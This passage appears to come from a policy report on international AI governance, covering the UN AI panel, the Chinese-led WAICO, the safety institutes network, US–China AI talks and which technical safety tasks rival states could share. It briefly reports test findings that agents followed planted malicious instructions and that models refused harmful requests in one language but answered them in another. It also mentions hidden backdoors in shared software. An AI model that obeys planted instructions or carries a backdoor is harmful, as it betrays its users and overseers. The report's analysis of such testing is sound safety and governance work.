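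The Assembly may reconsider the panel and the Dialogue at the review of the Global Digital Compact, during the session that begins in September 2027. The resolution sets no expiry date, so both would probably continue if governments failed to agree on a change. The current panel members' terms run until February 2029. To end the panel before then, the United States would need to win a vote in the Assembly, where only Paraguay supported the US position in 2026.

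## The Chinese-led organization, the network of safety institutes and the US–China dialogue

China voted for the UN panel in February 2026. Five months later, it and 28 other governments signed the founding agreement of the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The United States is not a member of WAICO, and China does not belong to the network in which the United States and its partners have tested AI models together. The two governments have a separate dialogue about AI, which they agreed to set up in September 2026.

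WAICO can act without US consent, and the network of safety institutes can act without China's, but neither body has much influence over what that rival does. The US–China dialogue includes the two countries that matter most, but either can stop it at any time.

### Who has joined WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin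 Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On November 9, a foreign ministry spokesman said the organization had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026). That is about a fifth of the UN's membership.

WAICO does not include the United States, but some of its members are security rivals. Georgia and Russia have had no diplomatic relations since their 2008 war. Iran and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's territory in January 2024. Vietnam fought China in 1979, and both Vietnam and Brunei dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. These governments have reason to care about who can outvote whom, and Vietnam in particular would want to know what China could pass over its objections.

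Part of WAICO's appeal to such a mixed group is that it sets few conditions for membership. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared China's proposal with fourteen other AI institutions and agreements in June 2026, a month before the signing. They found that no existing multilateral body combined WAICO's three main features: membership open to any sovereign state, no test of a state's values or political system, and an agenda that put development first. The Western-led bodies mostly admit states that share certain values, and they concentrate on rights and safety. The UN's bodies are open to all states but give human rights more prominence than WAICO does.

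Part of the comparison rests on an index of what each body emphasizes:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each item scores 0, 0.5 or 1. WAICO's proposal scored +2, the UN panel and dialogue 0, and the network of safety institutes −1. The formula has three positive terms and only two negative ones, so a body that scored 1 on all five items would total +1 instead of 0. The formula also treats safety as the opposite of development, although the Chinese plan announced alongside WAICO lists both among its principles. If WAICO set up a serious programme for testing dangerous models, its score would move towards those of the Western bodies. The index helps describe how governments present these institutions, but it is of little use for judging whether their members could work together.

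### What the public accounts of the agreement leave out

Guey and colleagues also gave each institution up to five points, one each for a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The WAICO proposal received one point. At that stage, nobody had specified who would fund WAICO or make its decisions. The safety institutes' network received three points, as did the UN panel and dialogue.

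The signed agreement may have settled some of this, but official accounts of it describe WAICO's aims and its headquarters in Shanghai, not its governing organs, voting rule or funding. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, but the site's summary doesn't cover these points either. The agreement may still contain a voting rule, but China's role as founder is not enough to infer what it is.

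Russia's foreign ministry said after the signing that it would keep helping to improve the organization's working mechanisms so that they reflect all members' interests, according to Rambler (2026), citing the news agency TASS. Some of the rules may therefore still be open to negotiation.

The evidence on military AI is a little better. Kazakhstan's government posted the agreement for public comment, with a deadline of July 15, the day before the signing ceremony. According to Mail.ru's summary (2026), WAICO is to develop common approaches to the governance, standardization and safe development of AI "exclusively for civilian purposes". This phrase probably limits what WAICO works on, similar to the UN panel's scope exclusion. It could instead express a view about how members should use AI, but that would be hard to reconcile with the military ambitions of several founders. The exact wording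 would matter if a member asked WAICO to discuss a model that both companies and armies use.

WAICO's listed functions would require very different amounts of agreement. Interfax (2026) reports that Russia's government mentions making technical standards more consistent, helping systems work together and supporting open-source development. Klerk.ru adds exchanges of experience, coordination of national AI strategies, and joint research and education. Members could run a training course for officials without much of a decision rule, because any member that isn't interested can stay away. A technical standard is harder to ignore if other members require it in their markets. WAICO has 38 members, as many as the OECD, but unanimity would probably be harder to reach because Brazil, Iran and Vietnam are unlikely to want similar things from AI standards.

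Funding could matter as much as votes. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) uses the budgets of twenty international organizations to estimate what an AI body might cost. A body that coordinates policy might need $50 million to $500 million a year, while one that spreads the benefits of AI to poorer countries might need $1 billion to $10 billion. China's foreign ministry says that WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, so an ambitious version could need a budget in the higher range.

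Curl recommends that an AI organization be able to carry out its core work without voluntary contributions. He also supports limits on how much of a programme's budget can come from one donor. Without such limits, a government can use its contributions to gain control that its votes don't give it. If China pays for most of WAICO's computing power and training, it could dominate even if members have equal votes, as the Soviet Union could in Intersputnik.

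### From signing to operating

A government that signs a treaty usually isn't bound by it until it also ratifies or formally accepts the text. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on November 6, according to the text of its decision carried by Xinhua (2026). The foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify it and described the step as a commitment to setting up the organization, so WAICO was evidently not fully running at that point.

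Russia's government followed within two weeks. Vesti.ru (2026) reported on November 18 that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that Russia would notify China, which keeps the treaty's records. Klerk.ru gives November 26 as the date of both the decree and the agreement's entry into force, so it may have confused the two.

WAICO's relationship with the UN is also unsettled. It is independent of the UN (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Russia wants it to treat the UN as the main forum for debate on AI and to support negotiations there. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023 (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His support makes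 it harder to describe WAICO simply as a competitor to the UN. Still, a founding member that fails to get its way in the General Assembly can now take its proposal to WAICO.

### Joint tests without a vote

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the United States took the chair. Most had a government office that tests AI models, or were setting one up. China created the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as its counterpart for dealing with foreign institutes, but has remained outside the network.

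The network has no treaty and no binding vote. As Curl explains, the institutes can share information without reaching a consensus. For a joint test, one or two institutes take the lead, and the others choose whether to take part and what to contribute, but they cannot stop the test. This allows more flexible participation than the WTO or ASEAN does, because a smaller group can begin without the others' permission.

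| Joint exercise | Led by | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages |
| Early 2025 | Singapore | two models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy and other harms |
| July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud) and the United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with software tools |

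The institutes learned mainly about testing methods from these exercises. In the language exercise, the same model could refuse a harmful request in one language and answer it in another, and software that graded the answers did not always agree with human graders. Institutes whose staff speak the languages could find such problems much more easily than one institute working alone. In the agent exercise, the participants concentrated on problems of method and did not try to rank the models. This helped keep the tests uncontroversial, because no company or government had to defend a bad score.

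The first two exercises used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements with the companies, but the other eight members of the network had no right to take part. The network avoided vetoes by its members because it had no decision rule, but it could not make a company provide access to unreleased models.

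Curl thinks the network's lack of formal procedures for coordination limited its value among countries that did not already work together. The members also set their own budgets, which varied widely. In 2024, the British institute had about £100 million and the American one had $10 million. Governments that trust each other can tolerate such gaps, but if China joined, each side would probably want written rules on who sees the test questions, who runs the model and who can publish the results.

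### When American policy changed

The Trump administration took office two months after the network's first meeting and was much less interested in AI safety as its predecessor had defined it. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's new tasks included resisting foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. The network's other nine members appear to have run the agent exercise that July without the center.

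In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, and the United States remained a member. The new name dropped "safety" but fitted the joint exercises the members had run.

An organization that needed American consent for its work programme could have stalled for most of 2025. The network carried on with the members that wanted to, and changed its name and leadership without having to amend a treaty. This flexibility also meant that the United States had no obligation to keep contributing. Its reduced role hurt the network because most of the leading developers are American, and the other institutes depend on goodwill for access to those developers' newest models.

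The renamed American center also showed how a technical test can become part of a rivalry. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on one of these models were on average twelve times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The Secretary of Commerce presented the evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The finding may well be correct, and it is useful to anyone who runs such agents. But China would be very unlikely to agree to joint tests if the United States could use the results this way without China's consent, and the United States would have the same concern about a Chinese report on an American model.

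### A dialogue with two members

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They did not hold a second round before President Biden left office, but he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Xi and Trump revived the idea at a summit in Washington in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, they agreed to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement on the memorandum gave few details.

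The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because "artificial" sounds to him like "fake". China has kept using "artificial intelligence", including in its account of the next summit. The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could matter if officials argued about the scope of the talks, because "super intelligence" could suggest only the most capable future systems, while "artificial intelligence" also covers the chatbots and military software in use now.

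A body with two members needs no elaborate decision rule, since every joint decision requires both. Agreement is easier than in a larger body in one respect, because fewer members have to accept a proposal. If each of two members independently had a 95% chance of accepting, both would accept about 90% of the time. But rivals do not decide independently, and there is no third member to propose a compromise or keep the body going if one of them leaves. India and Pakistan had the same problem in the Permanent Indus Commission, but their treaty provided for sending unresolved questions to outsiders. The US–China agreement has no known equivalent provision.

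An incident channel needs less agreement than a joint standard. If an AI system built in one country damages computers in the other, the first government can decide alone to send a warning, and the other only has to answer. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, preferably in advance, because a government that reports one may have to admit that it lost control of a system or reveal how it noticed.

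Trump wanted to share little beyond that. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit. He put the American lead at a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress. His position leaves room for warnings about accidents, which need not describe how a model works, but much less room for joint testing.

### Channels that closed in earlier crises

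The United States and China have set up channels for military emergencies before, but have repeatedly suspended or refused to use them during the disputes when they were most needed.

| Crisis | Who cut contact | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | China | high-level military contacts and arms control talks | military talks in January 2000 |
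| Collision of an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter, April 2001 | United States | most military exchanges | regular defence talks in December 2002 |
| American arms sale to Taiwan, October 2008 | China | military exchanges | February 2009 |
| American arms sale to Taiwan, January 2010 | China | military exchanges | late 2010 |
| Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, August 2022 | China | talks between commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea | from December 2023 |

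In the 2022 suspension, China halted not only military contacts but also cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, cross-border crime and the return of illegal immigrants. These other areas had little to do with Taiwan, so this was a clear case of security linkage. Climate talks resumed after about three months, but the two presidents did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023.

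In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, and China refused. The telephone link that the two defence ministries had set up in 2008 still existed, which shows that a channel can fail even when neither side has formally closed it. The United States also used contact to apply pressure that month, when its secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing.

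China has cut contact more often, and American officials usually attribute this to a difference in outlook. They see military channels as a safeguard that matters most when relations are bad, while China tends to see them as a product of good relations. Chinese officials also make a more strategic argument, that a hotline may encourage more American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast by making it safer to do so. This argument has some force, but it applies less well to AI accidents, because an escaped program could harm either country and neither gains much if the other finds out late.

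Averages can make an unreliable channel look much better than it is. Suppose that the other side answers 95% of messages in ordinary times but only 20% in a crisis, and that *c* is the share of AI incidents that happen during a crisis. The chance of an answer is

(1 − *c*) × 0.95 + *c* × 0.20

If one incident in ten happens in a crisis, the channel works about 88% of the time. If half do, it works only 58% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a high share of the incidents that matter most could plausibly happen in a crisis. Governments are more likely to use AI for cyberattacks, and to suspect each other of doing so, when they are already in conflict. An incident that looks like an attack may also start the crisis.

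A written rule could reduce this risk somewhat. The two governments could agree not to suspend the AI channel during disputes on other subjects, and their technical staff could exchange routine test messages so that each side would notice if the other stopped replying. China could still stop answering, as it did in 2023, but it would be breaking a specific promise and would lose warnings from the United States. Placing the channel with civilian agencies may also help, though the suspension of climate and drug talks in 2022 shows that civilian channels can be cut off too.

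### Chips, copied models and the Shenzhen summit

The AI dialogue began during a long dispute over computer chips. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce tightened the rules on remote access to them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains that the department wanted to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not find a solution.

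The other main dispute is about copying models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This can reproduce some of the original model's abilities at much lower cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Companies commonly distill their own models, and it is hard for outsiders to establish how much distillation contributed to a particular model.

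Copying is a particular problem for joint testing because copying a model and testing it both require sending it many questions and recording the answers. Curl noted in 2024 that AI companies were reluctant to give outsiders access for fear that others would use it to train competing models. In a dialogue, each side could avoid this by testing its own models and exchanging only conclusions, but each would then have to trust the other's tests.

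Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the new chip rules. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese account also included a joint promise to cooperate more on AI, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times, but the leaders announced no breakthrough. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place.

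The chip dispute did not stop the summit or the promise to cooperate. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, and CNA notes that Trump did not raise them in his opening remarks either. Both governments seem to have deliberately kept the dispute separate from cooperation. Xi also praised their cooperation on drugs and on returning illegal immigrants, two areas where China had suspended cooperation in August 2022. Suspended cooperation can evidently recover, but an incident channel suspended for a year would be of little use during that year.

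The calm in November may be due more to the two presidents than to any agreement on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing attributes the latest controls to divisions within the American administration, which gives it a reason to protect its relationship with Trump. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He has two years left in office, and his party lost both houses of Congress on November 3. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University, argued in Global Times that the election had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

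Other disputes could soon put more pressure on the dialogue. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But friendly meetings are weak evidence about the incident channel, since the earlier military channels also worked when relations were good. Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan, and a crisis there like the one in 2022 would be a much harder test.

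## Whether technical AI work can be kept apart from security disputes

In November 2026 the American and Chinese governments kept their dispute over chips out of their promises to cooperate on AI. It is much less clear whether they could keep the two apart for years, or through a crisis over Taiwan. The political scientist David Mitrany argued during the Second World War that sharing technical work was the best way for hostile states to begin to trust each other. Bargaining theorists later gave nearly the opposite advice, showing that two governments can sometimes agree on two issues together when they would have failed to agree on either one alone.

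### Mitrany's argument

Mitrany argued for separation in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. Many plans for the postwar world began with a constitution, often for a federation to which states would hand over some of their powers. Mitrany thought governments would balk, because they would first have to settle what they disagreed about most. He wanted them to start with work that several countries needed and none could do well alone, such as running railways or controlling disease. Each task would have its own agency, and the nature of the task would determine which states joined and what powers the agency had.

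One of Mitrany's models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency that built dams and supplied power across several states without changing their borders. Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, adds that Mitrany also looked to business, where companies already cooperated across frontiers. He became an adviser to the multinational Unilever the year his pamphlet came out.

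The theory holds that a government that would never share command of its army may agree to share a railway timetable, since it risks little and its citizens benefit. The officials who run the service find out whether the other side keeps its promises. If it does, they take on related tasks, and over time each country has more to lose from a war. On this view, trust results from cooperation and isn't needed to start it, which is why the theory appeals to people who want rivals to work together on AI safety. According to Anderson's *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), the planners of the United Nations took Mitrany's ideas into account when they set up its specialized agencies.

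Mitrany's claim that rivals can share a task has held up better than his claim that sharing it builds trust. Indian and Pakistani engineers met in the Permanent Indus Commission for decades, but this did not noticeably make their governments trust each other.

### Haas and the politics of technical work

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, revised the theory in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization (ILO). He kept the idea that cooperation can spread from one task to another. He thought it spreads when unions, employers, officials and governments each expect to gain and the organization's head finds a programme that serves enough of them, not because experts stand above politics. Ruggie and three co-authors (2008) write in their introduction to a reissue of the book that Haas credited the ILO with a meaningful body of labour law, but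 found that it could not rise above the politics of its member governments.

The main objection to separation is that someone has to decide what counts as technical, and that is a political decision. Iran, Russia and China called the IAEA's questions about Iranian uranium a technical matter when they wanted to keep the Security Council out of it. The governments that had voted to refer the issue to the Council disagreed.

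The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, is another example. An entry on its lists of controlled goods affects who can buy a chip or a machine tool, even though updating the lists looks like engineering work. Members must adopt every update by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates unilaterally.

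In *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, Hoffmann (1966) expected this kind of cooperation to reach a limit soon. European governments would give up some control over farming and trade, which he called low politics, for clear material benefits. They kept control of high politics, meaning foreign policy, security and the use of force. AI fits badly into this division because governments disagree about whether it is low or high politics. When the United States opposed the UN panel, it described AI as a matter of strategic competition, even though the panel's remit was civilian.

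The boundary between technical work and security disputes can also move. *Why Collaborate?* (Haas, 1980) argues that governments redefine issues as their knowledge and goals change. Agreement among experts can keep a definition stable for a while, as it did for nuclear energy in the 1950s and 1960s, when the few dissenters had no say in policy. Experts on frontier AI have no such agreement, so a subject that governments treat as routine engineering one year could become a state secret the next.

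These objections rule out the idea that some work is technical by nature and therefore safe from disputes. They don't rule out the more modest view that governments deliberately separate technical work from disputes and can also stop doing so. Ruggie worked for UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan from 1997, and he and his co-authors describe how he won over governments that disagreed. One of his methods, which he took from Haas, was to separate the technical side of an issue from its effects on power and rejoin them later.

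### Joining issues instead

Most of the publicized attempts to link issues deserved their bad reputation. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) observes that they mostly came from governments that were strong in one area and wanted to use that strength in another. President Nixon, for example, got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied. But the paper also points out that linking issues can benefit both sides, for the same reason that trade does.

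Suppose country A has better methods for testing AI models, and country B has data centres that A would like to inspect. The numbers show what each proposal is worth to each country.

| Proposal | Worth to A | Worth to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shares its test methods | −2 | +5 | A refuses |
| B admits inspectors to some data centres | +6 | −3 | B refuses |
| Both | +4 | +2 | both accept |

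If each of the two governments has a veto, both proposals fail when negotiated separately but pass when put to a single vote. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes this kind of linkage as countries forcing themselves to negotiate on two issues at once, and notes that it makes negotiations more costly.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, emphasizes that adding an issue can just as easily ruin a deal. Suppose that warning each other about AI incidents is worth +2 each to countries A and B, so both would accept it. B then insists that A also cancel an arms sale, which is worth −5 to A and +4 to B. The package is now worth −3 to A, so A refuses it and neither country gets the warnings. Removing the arms sale makes agreement possible, so Mitrany's advice is right in this case.

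The example so far assumes that each country cares only about its own gain, which security rivals do not. Suppose that each counts a fraction *k* of the other's gain as its own loss. The package of test methods and inspections is then worth

to A: 4 − 2*k*

to B: 2 − 4*k*

B refuses once *k* exceeds 0.5. If the same total gain were split evenly, at +3 each, both countries would accept the package for any *k* below 1. In general, both accept only while *k* is less than the smaller gain divided by the larger one. Rivals therefore need a fairly balanced package, and a negotiator who looks only for the largest total gain could easily choose one that the country gaining less rejects.

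Linked arrangements also tend to fail together. Suppose each of two exchanges has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both stop is 1% if they are separate, but 19% (1 − 0.9²) if each depends on the other, because either failure then ends both. But a government that would lose something valuable by stopping may be less likely to stop, so linking the exchanges could lower the 10% figure.

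Keeping technical work separate from security disputes seems to suit tasks that both rivals want anyway, such as incident warnings, while linking issues seems to suit tasks that would otherwise leave one side worse off. In the second case, it is probably safer to trade one technical task for another than for a concession on Taiwan or tariffs. Haas distinguished tactical links, which exist only to extract a concession, from substantive ones, where the parties agree that the issues affect each other. Test methods and inspections are linked in substance because inspectors need to know what to look for. India made resuming the Indus Waters Treaty conditional on Pakistan ending its support for terrorism, which was much closer to a tactical link.

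### What happened in earlier disputes

The table compares the bodies and exchanges in which a security shock hit work that was already under way.

| Body or exchange | Scope exclusion | Decision rule | Security shock | What happened to technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAARC | bilateral and contentious issues | unanimity | Uri attack, 2016 | existing centres continued, with little new work |
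| Indus Waters Treaty | claims unrelated to the rivers | agreement of both, then outside experts or judges | Pahalgam attack, 2025 | data exchange stopped, outside proceedings continued |
| ASEAN | none in general, but its AI guide omits military uses | consensus | Thai–Cambodian fighting, 2025 | continued |
| Arctic Council | military security | consensus | invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | paused, then partly resumed |
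| CERN's work with Russia | work for military requirements | two thirds of all members | invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | ended in 2024, except for a limited link through Dubna |
| ITER | non-peaceful uses | unanimity on major decisions | invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | continued |
| IAEA in Iran | none | simple majority on findings | Israeli and American attacks, 2025 | inspectors lost most access |
| OPCW in Syria | none | two thirds | chemical attacks and Russia's veto, 2017 | investigation continued from outside Syria |
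| UN panel on AI | military AI | majority vote to appoint members | American war with Iran, 2026 | continued |
| US–China climate talks | none | agreement of both | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | stopped for about three months |

Excluding security matters from a body's scope did not reliably protect its technical work. Of the six bodies with a clear exclusion, only ITER and the UN panel carried on largely as before, and ASEAN did the same without a general exclusion. Decision rules don't explain the difference well either. ITER and the Arctic Council both gave Russia a veto over important decisions, but they fared very differently.

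A better predictor of whether technical work continues after a security shock is whether it needs the rival to cooperate again. The UN panel could read published research, SAARC's centres already had buildings and staff, and the OPCW's investigators could examine samples outside Syria. River data, access to Iranian sites, Siberian field stations and climate talks all needed the other government to cooperate again each month or each visit, and these stopped. ITER is the main exception, because it needed Russia to keep sending parts and Russia did.

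CERN fits the pattern less well, because its own members chose to end work that could have continued with Russian scientists who were willing to stay. The pattern may also partly reflect hindsight, since it is easy to find one in ten cases whose outcomes are already known.

The table omits Intelsat because the Soviet Union stayed out until 1991, so Intelsat's technical work never had to survive a dispute between the two main rivals as members. The suspension of New START is a warning, however, because the political commitment outlasted the technical work meant to verify it, the reverse of what Mitrany would have expected. Wasil and colleagues note that after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, Russia and the United States both said they would keep to its limits on nuclear weapons, even though inspections had stopped.

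### Why frontier AI is harder to separate

A good test of whether an AI model can break into computer networks requires realistic targets, experts who can get the best performance out of the model, and a record of the attacks that worked. An attacker would want all of these, whereas ITER's magnets are of little direct use to an army. Tests of biological abilities could also help an attacker, since a well-designed set of questions can show which steps in making a pathogen specialists consider difficult.

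Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities are especially hard to classify. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers use such techniques to find out how dangerous a model could be, and developers use them to make models more capable. Some safety research is also hard to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make a model both less harmful and more useful to whoever runs it.

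The second difficulty is that a hospital, a bank and an air force can all use the same model. If American and Chinese researchers jointly made a model better at following instructions, both countries' militaries would get a more dependable model too, even if the body's founding text excluded military uses.

Rivals can still share some information with military value. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war. The United States could share the designs, despite their military subject, because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

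### Where rivals could cooperate

That example comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of the question for AI. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel. The study covers four risks of any joint project. The project could advance potentially harmful AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up with the leader. It could also expose secrets about other important technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

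They apply these questions to four areas of work. Protocols are written procedures and good practice, including common definitions of an AI incident. Verification means checking a claim about a model or a data centre. Evaluations measure what a model can do, and infrastructure covers shared software and computing power.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Chance to do harm |
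|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider protocols and verification the easier areas, though they do not advise against the other two. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and verification can confirm a claim without revealing anything new. For example, checking a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset is verification, while finding out what data it used is evaluation. The Open Skies Treaty applied a similar principle by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors whose resolution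 they had agreed on in advance.

The verification rating is more convincing for designing verification tools than for using them. The paper points out that inspectors who count the chips in a data centre could also learn about its hardware and security systems. A rival that helps to design a tool might hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to cheat. The paper suggests publishing the code and paying outsiders to look for flaws, which seems sensible for software but would be harder for tamper-proof chips.

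The study has other limits, several of which the authors acknowledge. They do not weigh the benefits of cooperation, so a project can rank as safe simply because it achieves little. They do not claim that their list of four risks is complete. The ratings are judgements, and none is worse than "moderate", which makes it hard to tell a slightly risky project from one that no government would accept. All the authors listed affiliations in North America or Europe, and Chinese officials might well disagree about what is sensitive, particularly about letting foreigners check data centres.

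Events in 2026 have mostly fitted the ranking. Bucknall and colleagues count joint reviews of published research as work on protocols, and the UN panel, which has both American and Chinese members, completed one in July. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which will need shared definitions of the kind the study recommends. A shared computing cluster, by contrast, looks less likely than in 2025, because the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips in November.

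In February, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying its Claude models. The rating for evaluations now looks too optimistic where testing means giving a rival access to a model. The American evaluation of DeepSeek's models also became political, even though it didn't require any access that China could refuse.

### What each task reveals

The four areas are too broad to guide decisions about what to share, because each contains very different tasks. Testing a rival's newest model would raise more concern than comparing incident definitions, even if both led to a common safety standard. The criteria used by Bucknall and colleagues suggest the following order of tasks, from least to most revealing. The last column applies the pattern from the earlier cases.

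| Task | What a rival learns | Needs the rival to act again each time? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | that a system failed, and perhaps how its owner noticed | yes |
| Test methods for ordinary harms, such as false or biased answers | how the other side writes and grades its questions | no, once published |
| Designing verification tools in the open | how the tools work, but not what they would find | no, once published |
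| Test results | what a model can do and where its safeguards fail | yes |
| Test methods for cyber or biological abilities | specialist knowledge and ways to get more out of a model | no, once shared |
| Using verification tools at a data centre | the site's hardware, layout and security | yes |
| Access to an unreleased model | its abilities at first hand, with a chance to copy some of them | yes |

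The order of tasks in the middle of the list is uncertain. A result reported only as "below the agreed danger level" reveals very little, while a full set of transcripts could reveal more than the test method would. Governments can also move a task up or down the list, for example by running tests inside secure computing environments that hide the questions from the model's owner and the model from the testers. Early trials suggest that such environments can at least keep the test data private.

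Test methods for ordinary harms are probably the easiest work to protect from a dispute. They reveal little, and a method that both sides have published remains usable if one of them stops talking. Designs for verification tools share these advantages. In a precedent from 1988, the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring each other's nuclear explosions, which helped their governments make progress on arms control.

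Incident alerts usually reveal even less, but they are much easier to interrupt, as China showed when it refused to take an American call in February 2023. If the two governments published a common format for alerts and a list of what counts as an incident, at least those terms would survive a suspension and would not need to be renegotiated when alerts resumed.

The safest tasks reveal the least about what worries each side most. A shared method for grading biased answers, for example, does not show whether the other country has a model that can disable a power grid. Wasil and colleagues plausibly expect governments to accept more openness about AI as they see greater risks from it. But a government that takes those risks more seriously may also see its model as a more valuable weapon and want to hide it. Giving access to unreleased models is therefore the task least likely to stay separate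 from security disputes. If rivals ever agree to it, they will probably do so through a balanced trade in which each side opens something to the other at the same time.

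## Which decision rule for which task of an AI body

Two rivals that agree to trade test methods for inspections must still decide who may order an inspection and what happens if the inspectors find a violation. Proposals for international AI bodies usually start with the tasks, and several leave the voting rule for later. Two recent drafts specify a voting rule. One would give the United States a majority of the votes, and the other would give the United States and China a veto each.

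### Who decides in the proposals

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues described four possible bodies: a commission to assess the evidence, an organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. They expected politics to make the commission's work difficult and doubted that standards could keep up with the technology. These are different problems, so one decision rule is unlikely to solve both.

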